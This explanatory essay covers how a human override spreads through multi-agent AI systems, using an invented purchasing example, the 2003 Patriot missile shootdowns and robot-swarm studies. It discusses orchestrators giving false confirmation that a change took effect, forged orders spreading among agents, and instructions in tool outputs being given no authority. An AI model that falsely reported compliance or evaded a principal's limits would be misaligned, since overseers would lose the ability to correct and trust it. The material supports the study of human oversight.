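# Human override and changing goals in systems of AI agents

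## What it takes to change the goal of a system of agents

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model picks an action, such as a web search or a purchase, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks again. Developers increasingly put several agents on one job, with one dividing the work among the rest. For example, OpenAI's newest models support a beta feature in which a root agent delegates to subagents that work in parallel.

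An override is any instruction that changes work already under way. The person in charge may want the agents to stop, wait, pursue something else or take fewer risks. A single agent gets the instruction directly from that person. In a system of many agents, the instruction usually passes through at least one other agent before it reaches those doing the work, and they keep working in the meantime.

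### A manager, an orchestrator and six buyers

In an invented example, a finance manager has $40,000 to equip a new office and gives the job to an AI system. One agent, the orchestrator, divides the shopping list into six parts and assigns each to a purchasing agent, which looks for suppliers and places orders. The manager is the principal, the person or organisation whose goal the agents ought to serve. The purchasing agents are subagents because they get their tasks from another agent, not from her.

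The line from manager to orchestrator to purchasing agent is a delegation chain, the series of people and agents an instruction passes through before someone acts on it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes longer chains, where agent A delegates to B and B passes part of the task to C. A may then be unable to watch C, because A's agreement is with B, and B may have commercial reasons to hide its supplier.

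A handoff is any point in the chain where one agent passes a task, a summary or a result to another. Some developers use the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff means that a specialist agent takes control of the conversation. The alternative is for a manager agent to keep control and call specialists as tools. The purchasing system works this second way, but it still has handoffs in the wider sense whenever one agent assigns a task to another or reports back.

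Each model runs inside a harness, which *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) defines as the software layer that mediates between the model and its environment. The harness runs the tools, holds the permissions and delivers the messages. The paper also makes a distinction that is important for overrides. Standing instructions are text that the model reads and may or may not comply with, whereas a mandatory check has to sit in software outside the model's discretion. For example, "Spend no more than $40,000" in a purchasing agent's instructions is only guidance, while a payment tool that refuses any order that would take the total past $40,000 enforces the limit.

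An order for chairs is also a side effect, a change that an agent makes outside itself, as are payments, emails and deleted files. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, calls for extra care with such actions because some are difficult or impossible to reverse. If the manager changes her mind while an agent is comparing chairs, she loses a little computing time, but once the agent has bought them, somebody has to send them back.

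### Four kinds of override

The manager can stop the agents, which ends the work, or pause them so that they can resume later. She can give them a new goal, such as equipping staff who work from home rather than equipping an office. An override that replaces or amends the goal while work continues is called an objective revision. She can also set a new risk limit. She expresses her risk tolerance, meaning how much chance of harm or error she accepts, through limits, permissions and approval rules. A smaller budget caps what the agents' mistakes can cost. She could also add an approval gate, where the software waits for a person's consent, or remove one if the agents have proved reliable.

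Tomašev and colleagues likewise list events that should make a delegating agent reconsider its arrangements, with a changed objective or an added constraint listed separately from a cancelled task. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) shows the practical difference in a design that lets a subagent pause and ask the orchestrator for changes to its task or set-up. The orchestrator can terminate the subagent, which ends its run immediately, or revise the set-up, in which case the subagent continues with its earlier work history and the new configuration and has to make sense of the two together.

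That is why a new goal or a new limit is harder to verify than a stop. A stopped agent should do nothing, so if the order log shows no purchases after the stop and no process is still running, the manager has most of the evidence she needs, though software stops can fail in their own ways. A pause is about as easy to check until the agents resume. A redirected agent keeps working, so she has to check that its work follows the new goal or limit.

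Suppose the manager switches from buying equipment for the office to buying it for home workers, and the next order is for twelve monitors. An agent might place that order whether or not it received the new goal. An order for a conference table would show that an agent was still buying for the office, but the agent would only place one if it had furniture on its list. Similarly, an agent can stay under a new limit only because a supplier's website is down, and nobody would notice that it was still following the old limit.

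The orchestrator also has more to work out when the goal changes than when the system is stopped. It can stop all six purchasing agents with the same instruction, but a new goal may require one to cancel its list, another to double it and a third to carry on as before, so the orchestrator has to divide the job again.

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) treats changing the goal of a system of agents as an open research problem. In its formal model, a person assigns weights to cost, speed and quality, can re-rank them during the work, and might not show the weights directly to the agent in charge. Established methods for balancing several objectives assume that the objectives are fixed in advance, while methods that learn from human preferences usually reduce those preferences to a single score.

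They also tested manager agents built on GPT-5 in 20 simulated workflows, with five runs of each. A manager that reasoned through the work and could intervene at any point averaged 0.31 for goal completion, while one that assigned every task at the start and then left the workers alone averaged 0.50. The intervening manager respected constraints better, scoring 0.59 against 0.48. These experiments are indirect evidence about overrides, because they did not isolate the effect of a mid-course change and OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Still, they suggest that an orchestrator's interventions can do damage even when they respond to a real need.

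### One change in six steps

The purchasing agents from the earlier example have spent $22,000 of their $40,000 budget when the manager learns of a shortfall elsewhere and decides to cut the remaining $18,000 to $5,000. The change goes through six steps: the manager states it, the orchestrator interprets it, the orchestrator relays it, each agent adopts it, orders already in progress finish or are cancelled, and someone confirms the result.

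Even a simple instruction to change the goal can be ambiguous. She writes, "Cut the remaining budget to $5,000," and means $5,000 from the moment of her decision. An agent that reads the message two minutes later may start counting from then, allowing $5,000 on top of whatever it has spent in between. "Total spending must not exceed $27,000" would mean the same thing whenever anyone read it.

The orchestrator then has to interpret the message, which it may not receive straight away. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that the company's lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish before proceeding, and could not steer them while they ran. This design causes delay however quickly the model processes the message.

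Once the orchestrator has the message, it must decide which earlier instructions the new one replaces. The *Model Spec* says that a later instruction supersedes an earlier one of equal authority if it contradicts it or makes it irrelevant, and that when it is unclear whether the subject has changed, the model should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant. These rules settle which budget applies, but not whether "have everything here by Friday" still stands when there is no longer money for everything.

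The orchestrator must also divide the $5,000 limit among six agents. If it tells every agent "the limit is $5,000", each may treat that as its own limit, and together they could spend $30,000. If it splits the limit equally, each agent gets $833. At $300 per order, each can place two orders. Together they spend $3,600, and the other $1,400 goes unused because no agent has enough left for a third order.

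Wording also matters when agents relay a change to one another, because each handoff can lose part of the meaning. Anthropic found that when its lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", subagents misread the task or repeated each other's searches. One looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated work on supply chains in 2025. The company concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. A relayed change probably needs the same care. A purchasing agent told only to "be careful with money" could reasonably switch to cheaper chairs and buy just as many.

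Adoption is a separate step because an agent can receive a message without acting on it. One possible obstacle is that the message lacks authority. By default, the *Model Spec* gives no authority to instructions in quoted text or tool outputs, which is a sensible protection against malicious web pages. But if the system delivers the new limit to a purchasing agent in a tool's output, and nothing with higher authority tells the agent to trust it, the agent should ignore the limit.

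An agent may also accept a spending limit but miscalculate the total, for instance by leaving out delivery charges. OpenAI distinguishes such execution errors from misunderstandings, such as when a user asks an assistant to clean up the desktop and it deletes every file. Better wording may prevent a misunderstanding, but it won't correct the agent's arithmetic.

Some orders were already in progress when the manager issued the override. An agent may have sent a payment and be waiting for the supplier's reply. Cancelling could incur a fee, or reverse the payment after the goods have left the warehouse, so a badly handled cancellation can be worse than letting the order finish. Tomašev and colleagues propose basing the response on whether a failure is reversible. A reversible failure can lead to automatic reassignment of the task, while an irreversible and critical one should lead to immediate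 termination or a human decision. They also want delegation contracts to set compensation for cancelled tasks in advance.

The last requirement is confirmation, which is evidence that the override has taken effect. If the orchestrator replies "Understood, I have updated the budget", that may be true only of its own notes, so the order ledger is better evidence. In a longer chain, the manager may have no access to the last agent's ledger. For a chain in which A delegates to B and B delegates to C, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that B should check C's work and send A a signed report, so that A in effect monitors B's ability to monitor C. The signature proves who wrote the report but not that B checked properly, so they would have a third party certify B's checking. False confirmation is particularly harmful because it leads the manager to stop watching.

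### What the delay costs

The propagation delay is the time from issuing an override until the last affected agent acts on it. The following figures, invented like the rest of the example, count from when the manager begins to write.

She needs 20 seconds for the message. The orchestrator is in the middle of a turn, so it reads the message 40 seconds later, then takes 15 seconds to relay it. The purchasing agents read new messages only between rounds of work, and in the worst case each has just begun a 60-second round, which brings the total to 135 seconds.

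Each of the six agents places one $300 order every 30 seconds. If the orders are evenly spaced, the system places one every five seconds and spends an average of $60 a second.

| What is happening | Seconds | Orders placed meanwhile | Money spent meanwhile | Total spent if this took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager writes the message | 20 | 4 | $1,200 | $6,900 |
| Orchestrator finishes its turn | 40 | 8 | $2,400 | $5,700 |
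| Orchestrator relays the change | 15 | 3 | $900 | $7,200 |
| Agents finish their current round | 60 | 12 | $3,600 | $4,500 |
| Whole delay | 135 | 27 | $8,100 | |

By the time the agents act on the new $5,000 limit, they may have placed 27 orders worth $8,100, which is $3,100 over. The seventeenth order breaks the limit after 85 seconds, before the purchasing agents have read the message. If every agent were halfway through its round when the message came, the total would still be 21 orders and $6,300. An agent that then started counting its share of the $5,000 from zero would add to the overspending.

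As the last column shows, removing the agents' 60-second wait is the only single change that keeps spending under $5,000. It is also the easiest to make, because nobody has to speed up or interrupt a model. The payment tool compares the running total with the limit before every order, so a new limit takes effect as soon as the relay delivers it to the tool, even if the agents are still busy with their round. In the example, the relay ends after 75 seconds, with $4,500 spent. The tool allows one more order, for a total of $4,800, and refuses the next. The tool has to reserve the money before it releases each payment. Otherwise two agents could check the same last $300 at the same moment and both spend it.

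Shortening the orchestrator's 40-second delay would be harder because the orchestrator would have to take messages while its subagents run. Anthropic expected such asynchronous designs to cause problems with coordination, inconsistent state and spreading errors.

The payment check leaves little margin, however. A seventh purchasing agent would raise spending to $70 a second, and the agents would spend $5,250 before the limit reached the payment tool. The manager would do better to set the limit in the tool herself, which would avoid waiting for the orchestrator's turn and the relay and leave only her own 20 seconds of delay. She could also pause all payments there first and write the message to the agents afterwards.

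Another approach is to limit the agent's authority from the start. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a proposal for digital identities for agents, gives the example of a credential that lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times and then expires automatically. Expiry limits how long an outdated permission can last, but a principal who wants to lower the trading limit before then must still revoke the credential. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic revocation along the whole delegation chain for agents that behave suspiciously, and a principal who has simply changed her mind could presumably use the same mechanism.

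A hard ceiling makes the new risk limit nearly as easy to verify as a stop, because the manager can read the total. The agents still need the message, or they will keep submitting orders that the tool refuses, and the last $5,000 will go to whichever agent orders first, perhaps for plants while the staff have no desks. The payment tool helps even less with a change from office to home workers, because it can add up prices but can't check whether a purchase serves the new goal.

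## The Patriot missile shootdown of April 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft less than two weeks apart. After the first shootdown, of a British Tornado, commanders changed the launcher settings to make another mistake less likely. A battery using the new settings then shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

The batteries used Patriot, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. A person must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the computer fires unless a person stops it. Commanders who wanted Patriot units to take fewer risks therefore had to change what both people and computers did, and their orders had to pass through several levels of command. A US-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia controlled air defence, an Army headquarters in Kuwait commanded the Patriot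 units, and below them battalion command centres directed the individual batteries.

### One word for how much risk to accept

In US air defence doctrine, a commander sets the risk tolerance of many units at once by declaring one of three weapons control statuses. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

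Weapons free and weapons tight differ in how crews treat aircraft they can't identify. If ten unknown aircraft approach and one is hostile, weapons free lets a crew fire at all ten, while weapons tight makes it wait until it knows which one is the enemy. Weapons free therefore carries a higher risk of killing friendly aircrew but a lower risk of letting an attacker through.

A one-word order is quick to send and hard to garble, and every crew learns its meaning in advance. But its effect depends on how well the crew can identify targets, and even weapons hold, the strictest status, lets crews fire in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq. Its job was to stop ballistic missiles, and its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crew that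 shot down the Tornado mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, so weapons hold would not have forbidden the shot.

The Board also explained why small error rates mattered. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. A 1-in-20,000 chance of a mistaken Patriot shot on each sortie would have meant an expected loss of about two aircraft, which is how many the coalition lost to Patriot fire.

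### The Tornado and the new settings

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile destroyed it and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, gives the time as 23:48 on 22 March, or 02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait. The time difference explains why some sources give 22 March and others 23 March, but not why *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives 24 March.

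The aircraft had just begun its descent, and its path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The inquiry considered those criteria too broad because they covered missiles from around the world instead of being based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

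The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado appears to have been in semi-automatic mode. Scharre describes it that way and says its operator accepted the computer's identification, which fits the inquiry's account of a crew making a decision. Slides from a course published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) instead recorded a belief that the shootdowns happened in automatic mode.

The crew also lacked information that others had. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) concludes that the battery could not have recognised the Tornado's signal even if there had been one. The RAF inquiry had found, however, that the battery could still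 read the encrypted Mode 4, and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. It blamed a fault in the Tornado's equipment, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display.

Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The radar continued to track targets, but the launchers could not fire until someone returned them to ready. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, thinks in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look before any shot. According to *Army of None*, the Army also ordered batteries to use semi-automatic mode for anti-radiation missiles but let them stay in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for a decision. The flight time of one Iraqi ballistic missile, the Al Samoud, was three to four minutes,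 according to the MIT slides.

The new settings therefore gave uneven protection. To fire at a supposed anti-radiation missile, a crew had to bring the launchers to ready and then approve the shot. But if the computer was already tracking a supposed ballistic missile when the launchers came to ready, it would fire without further approval, so an order that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to shoot.

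### What happened on 2 April

On 2 April, near Karbala, a battalion command centre was dealing with reports of an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer directing the batteries, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. Two interceptors hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

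US Central Command, which ran the war, published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* and The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describe the summary. The main accounts of the shootdown differ on several points.

| Point | Central Command, 2004 | Hawley, 2017 | *Army of None*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
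| What looked like a missile | The F/A-18 itself | A false track caused by radar interference | A false track, probably caused by another Patriot radar |
| The order | Bring the battery to "launch status" | Bring the launchers to ready | Bring the launchers from standby to "operate" |
| Purpose of the order | To launch an interceptor quickly | To prepare for a possible launch | To respond to an apparent missile |
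| Blame | No disciplinary action warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand | Nobody found at fault |

The three descriptions of the order probably all refer to the same setting, which they call "launch status", "ready" and "operate". The Washington Post reported, in its own paraphrase, that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In the passage that NBC News quotes, the centre ordered the battery to launch status and two missiles were launched, which leaves open whether anyone gave a separate command to fire. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but it gave no public details.

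Some parts of the well-known story that a preparatory order fired a missile are better supported than others. All three accounts include an order to raise the launchers' readiness. Hawley and Scharre both report that the launch followed automatically. Only Hawley reports that the director did not intend to fire, and Central Command's statement that the staff had to launch quickly suggests otherwise.

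Hawley had unusually good access. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes how his team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable staff and watched Patriot training and operations. But he published his account of the director's intention 14 years after the event, in what he calls a mostly personal story. If he is wrong about the intention, the order did what the director wanted, and the mistake was believing there was a missile.

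### Which causes the evidence supports

In every account, the command centre acted on a missile that did not exist, but the origin of the false track is less certain. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars operating close together and following the same aircraft could produce false ballistic missile tracks. The batteries near Karbala were spread out along the road to Baghdad, an unusual arrangement that may have made their radar coverage overlap.

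This could partly reconcile the accounts, since someone summarizing the incident might easily describe a false track, produced while radars followed White's jet, as a jet mistaken for a missile. But *Army of None* adds that the F/A-18 was answering IFF queries and that the radar also correctly showed it as an aircraft, which fits a separate false track better than a simple misidentification. Once launched, the interceptors searched for the supposed missile with their own seekers and found the F/A-18 nearby. Interference is the more convincing explanation, although the Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

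According to Central Command, staff at the command centre also grew more confident because a second battery reported the same missile. If interference between the radars had created the track, the second report was not an independent check.

If Hawley is right about the director's intention, the director's ignorance of the mode contributed more to the shootdown than his ambiguous order did. A clear order, such as "Bring your launchers to ready, but do not fire," would not have prevented the firing if the crew had readied the launchers without leaving automatic mode. If the director had known the mode, he could have ordered semi-automatic control first, or left the launchers in standby while someone checked the track.

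Hawley allows that the director may have known the mode and forgotten it under pressure. A briefing beforehand would help only a director who had never been told. A reply from the battery before it acted, such as "We are in automatic mode and have a missile track. Ready means fire," would help in either case.

Training is the best documented of the four causes, though much of the evidence concerns Patriot crews in general. The RAF inquiry found that the crew who shot down the Tornado were fully trained, but had been taught to react quickly and trust the system rather than to recognise false alarms. The Army board, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The Defense Science Board also found that operators had learned to trust the software.

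Better training would probably have helped more with the Tornado than with the F/A-18. According to *Army of None*, operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected the fault or taught crews about it. The interference in the F/A-18 case was new, but crews could still have practised what each combination of mode and launcher status would do, which the director needed to know.

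*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Army bought and developed the system. The manufacturer, Raytheon, left most user feedback until development was nearly complete, when changing the basic design was no longer practical. According to the study, though, this explains the false tracks less well than the other failures, because they arose from an interaction that would have been hard to predict.

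An operator can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight, so the crew had one more chance to stop the shot. Hawley reports that the Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley considered this unfair and an example of hindsight bias. White's father told reporters that the missiles hit less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. In that time, someone on the ground would have had to realise that the target was false, when the crew had just become more confident that it was real.

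### Acting unless told not to

Patriot's automatic mode resembles what the US Navy calls command by negation, in which a subordinate acts on his own initiative and keeps his superior informed, and the superior intervenes only to forbid something. This suits fast threats because the subordinate does not have to wait for permission. But silence counts as consent, so the superior must know what is about to happen and get any late change to the subordinate before he acts.

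Standby was meant to require human consent instead, at least for the final step, since no launcher could fire until somebody raised its status. But the same order both prepared the launcher and gave consent, so the director could not prepare a launcher without also consenting to let it fire.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its specific approval for every engagement. Hawley thinks this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such approval. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at defended areas, so the rule was never tested against them. It would have reduced mistaken shots but also left the troops less protected.

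Commander's intent is a different way to delegate, in which the commander states the purpose and the result to achieve, and subordinates choose the means. To make a late change, the commander has to explain how the purpose has changed, and subordinates have to understand it well enough to revise their own plans. This takes longer than obeying a one-word order, and two units may reach different conclusions. But subordinates can handle situations that the commander did not foresee. If the director had told the battery that he wanted more time to check the track, a crew that knew its launchers were in automatic mode could have warned him or kept the launchers in standby.

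The Patriot computer could not have used such an explanation, because it applied fixed rules to the track, the mode and the launcher status. Only the people involved interpreted language. A language-model orchestrator also interprets prose, so it might detect that "get ready" would release a shot and request confirmation before relaying it, or it might misread an order that any soldier would understand. The Patriot case offers no evidence on how often either would happen.

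The comparison fits the harness better, because its permission settings can also give an ordinary message unexpected effects. Suppose the manager in the previous section's purchasing example pauses the payment tool while twelve orders are waiting, and later asks an agent to switch it back on "so that we're ready". If the tool pays waiting orders automatically, it will send all twelve payments, no matter how well the agent understands English.

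### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2023 text, which the department may have amended since, requires interfaces that show trained operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. For systems that use AI, the directive also calls for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

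Patriot crews in 2003 could already disengage by lowering the launchers to standby, leaving automatic mode or aborting an interceptor in flight. But on Hawley's account, the director did not know which mode the system was in, so the rule on showing the system's status addresses this accident more directly than the rule on deactivation. A display in the battery's control station would not have been enough, because the director was at the battalion command centre.

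Hawley is sceptical of such requirements. He writes that systems such as Patriot had been subject to a rule requiring "positive human control" for about 20 years, and that officials often treated the rule as met when there was little more than someone sitting at the controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so it calls for certification before the government awards a contract.

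Patriot's history supports that argument. Its automatic mode used engagement logic from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles, where commanders would accept a very high risk of error because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot worked in crowded airspace, where mistakes were more likely and the same tolerance made much less sense. But the mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. Commanders in Iraq could switch it off, or leave it on and put the launchers in standby.

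## Robot swarms and learning teams given a new command

Researchers can give simulated robots the same command many times, change one condition and measure the difference. Nobody can rerun the Patriot accident this way to find out which cause mattered most. The simulations help show how long a new command takes to spread through a group and how repeated interruptions affect robots that learn from experience.

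### How a command spreads from robot to robot

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that coordinate through local rules, each reacting to its neighbours and surroundings. Walker (2017), in *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, explains that no robot has information about what the whole group is doing, and that an operator usually can't address robots individually. The group can therefore carry on after losing a few robots. But to give it a new goal, the operator has to influence how the robots interact so that their combined behaviour achieves that goal.

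An operator might switch every robot to another built-in behaviour, such as spreading out, or adjust a setting such as the distance between robots. She might also place virtual beacons that affect any robot nearby. In one comparison that Walker reviews, untrained operators did better at a foraging task when they selected behaviours than when they placed beacons. An operator might also steer one robot, the leader, and let the others respond to it.

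An invented example shows how slow that can be. A number of robots, *n*, follow a leader in a line, and the leader turns to a new heading. Each follower senses only the robot in front of it and the robot behind it, and turns towards the average of their headings. Its turning speed is the sum of the two differences:

speed of robot *i* = (heading of robot *i* − 1 minus its own) + (heading of robot *i* + 1 minus its own)

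The last robot has no robot behind it, so only the first difference counts. At the start, only the first follower senses any change. The second starts to turn only once the first has moved, and so on down the line.

The followers' remaining errors are a mixture of *n* patterns, each shrinking exponentially at its own rate. The slowest shrinks at a rate of 2 − 2cos(π/(2*n* + 1)). The time constant is one divided by that rate, which is the time this pattern takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. In the table, one unit of time is the time constant for a leader with a single follower.

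| Followers | Slowest rate | Time constant | Time until the last robot has made 90% of the turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0810 | 12.3 | 31 |
| 10 | 0.0223 | 44.8 | 114 |
| 20 | 0.0059 | 170.4 | 433 |

Doubling the line's length nearly quadruples the delay. When an angle θ is small, 2 − 2cos θ is close to θ², so the time constant grows roughly with the square of the length. If each robot turned at the average of the two differences instead of their sum, the time constants would be 20.4 for five followers and 81.2 for ten, again almost four times as long.

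Even the first follower, right beside the leader, turns slowly. It needs about 16 units to make 90% of its turn in the line of five and 29 in the line of ten, because the robot behind keeps pulling it back towards the old heading.

The followers in this example don't know which robot is the leader. *Explicit vs. Tacit Leadership in Influencing the Behavior of Swarms* (Amraii, Walker and colleagues, 2014) compares this kind of averaging, called consensus, with a method called flooding, in which a robot copies the leader, or a neighbour that has already aligned with the leader, and ignores all other robots. Under flooding, a command moves along the line one robot at a time, so doubling the length of the line only doubles the delay. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) shows a comparison in which flooding took 20 iterations and consensus took 4,000.

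When Amraii and colleagues had people steer a simulated swarm between goal points, flooding was significantly more effective than consensus, but consensus kept the swarm better connected. Flooding was also slightly more sensitive to noise in their simulations, probably because each robot copies the errors of the one before it, while consensus reduces errors by averaging.

The evidence from human operators is mixed on this last point. Amraii and colleagues found that sensing errors hurt both methods equally when people were in control, but Walker, Amraii and colleagues (2014), in *Control of Swarms with Multiple Leader Agents*, found that errors affected flooding more. They also tested swarms with several leaders, and varied how many links could separate a robot from the nearest leader. Operators reached far fewer goals when the limit rose from one link to two, but raising it to three or four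 made no significant further difference. Extra leaders may therefore help mainly when nearly every robot has one as a direct neighbour.

Language-model agents can respond to a new goal in similar ways. They can weigh it against what the other agents are still doing, as robots do under consensus, or recognise the message as the principal's and pass it on unchanged, as robots do under flooding. Passing it on unchanged is faster, but it also spreads a mistaken or forged order faster.

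### What a broadcast costs

The operator can avoid relays by broadcasting to every robot at once. If each follower in the line turned directly towards the broadcast heading, at a speed equal to its remaining error, all of them would complete 90% of the turn in 2.3 units of time, however many there were.

This works only if every robot can receive the message. Small robots may have weak radios, and underwater communication is difficult. Walker describes a group of ocean robots that could exchange data with their operators only at the surface. A robot that had just dived would have followed the old command until it surfaced again.

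Each robot also has to interpret the broadcast by itself. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) included this problem in an experiment with 40 simulated robots, described in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*. The operator broadcast a heading, but every robot misjudged its own orientation by a large random amount and set off somewhat off course. To correct this, each robot compared directions with its neighbours every two seconds and adopted the average.

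The robots received the broadcast at the same time, but they still needed time to agree on a direction. If every robot could sense every other, one round of averaging would be enough. With a sensing range of four metres, agreement took longer, and the direction they settled on usually differed somewhat from the one commanded. An operator who saw the whole swarm moving the same way therefore couldn't be sure that it had adopted her heading.

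### When it pays to wait

For robots that work independently, researchers measure neglect tolerance, the time an operator can leave a robot alone before its performance suffers. If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others while the first works, and so can manage seven in total. Sycara calls such figures an upper bound with many practical limits. The calculation also assumes that neglect can only harm performance.

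A swarm sometimes does better if the operator lets it settle after one command before giving the next, an effect Walker and colleagues named neglect benevolence. One reason is that frequent changes of direction can break a swarm apart, because some robots turn while others are still following the previous command, until they lose contact. In an example of Sycara's, only four robots reached the new goal when the operator gave the command as soon as the goal changed, but all the robots reached it when the operator delayed the command.

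Another reason is that pursuing the old goal can move the swarm towards the new one. Suppose robots are spreading out from a single point into a circle with a radius of 10 metres. Each robot's speed in metres per second equals the distance in metres it still has to go, so it slows down as it approaches. The operator now wants a radius of 8 metres. If she sends the new target at once, the robots need 4.4 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of it. If she leaves the old target in place, they reach 8 metres after 1.6 seconds, and she can then send the new target to hold them there. She could therefore meet a two-second deadline only by waiting to send the new target.

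Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) defined the idea formally in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*. Their definition depends on the rules by which the swarm moves, a performance measure such as time to the goal, one possible command and the states the operator wants to reach. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command there makes performance worse than giving it later. A system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

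They also proved that a class of linear systems has this property, and wrote an algorithm that calculates the best time to give a command. In one test with robots in a room, the best time was 20.6 seconds, and a command at 10.0 seconds came too early. Sycara describes the class as all stable linear systems whose rules don't change over time. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the definition requires only one state in which waiting helps. In the circle example, waiting helps while the radius is below 8 metres and makes things worse after that.

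The argument for waiting is also weaker for a stop than for a change of goal, because moving towards the old goal may bring a swarm closer to a new one but doesn't bring it closer to standing still. An operator might still delay a stop to control where the robots end up, for example to keep them from blocking a doorway.

### Forty robots and a ten-second delay

Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to guide a robot swarm around a simulated area of 100 by 100 metres and find 40 coloured targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm was of little use. The operators could stop the robots, give them a heading, or apply constraints that pulled distant neighbours together and pushed close ones apart.

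Each participant did the task three times, under different conditions. One condition had no communication delay. In another, each command took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the display of the swarm was 10 seconds out of date, so participants had to wait 20 seconds to see the first effect of a command. The robots moved at half a metre per second and could travel 10 metres in that time. The third condition had the same delay, but the screen also showed each robot's predicted position, based on its heading and speed.

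| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of areas rich in targets (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands given | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

The delay significantly reduced the number of targets found and the coverage. With the prediction, neither differed significantly from the condition without delay. The study had only 21 participants, so this doesn't show that the prediction removed the whole effect. Going by the averages, the prediction recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half of the lost coverage.

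The swarm's connectivity score was higher in both conditions with a delay. This score is zero if the swarm has split into separate groups and rises as the robots have more links to one another. Walker and colleagues argue that the delay made operators wait to see a command's effect before giving another, which gave the robots time to settle. They treat this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

This evidence is indirect because nobody assigned some operators to wait and others to act quickly. The delay made operators wait but also gave them an outdated picture, and overall they found fewer targets. Operators who also had the prediction gave almost as few commands as those with only the delay, yet found more targets on average. This suggests that the outdated picture did more harm than the waiting.

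The operators also often applied constraints before they could see the effect of a heading command. With the delay, they applied them more than 20 seconds after the heading command in only 27% of cases. Operators who applied constraints most often kept the swarm better connected but had larger errors in its heading. Those who applied them least often got the robots to agree on a heading after 74% of commands, but covered less ground. The number of targets found did not differ between these groups.

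Walker later put the result more strongly in a dissertation, writing that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse than those who let the swarm adjust. The 2012 paper gives less support for this. It links frequent commands to lower connectivity and coverage, but also describes two different strategies that were both successful.

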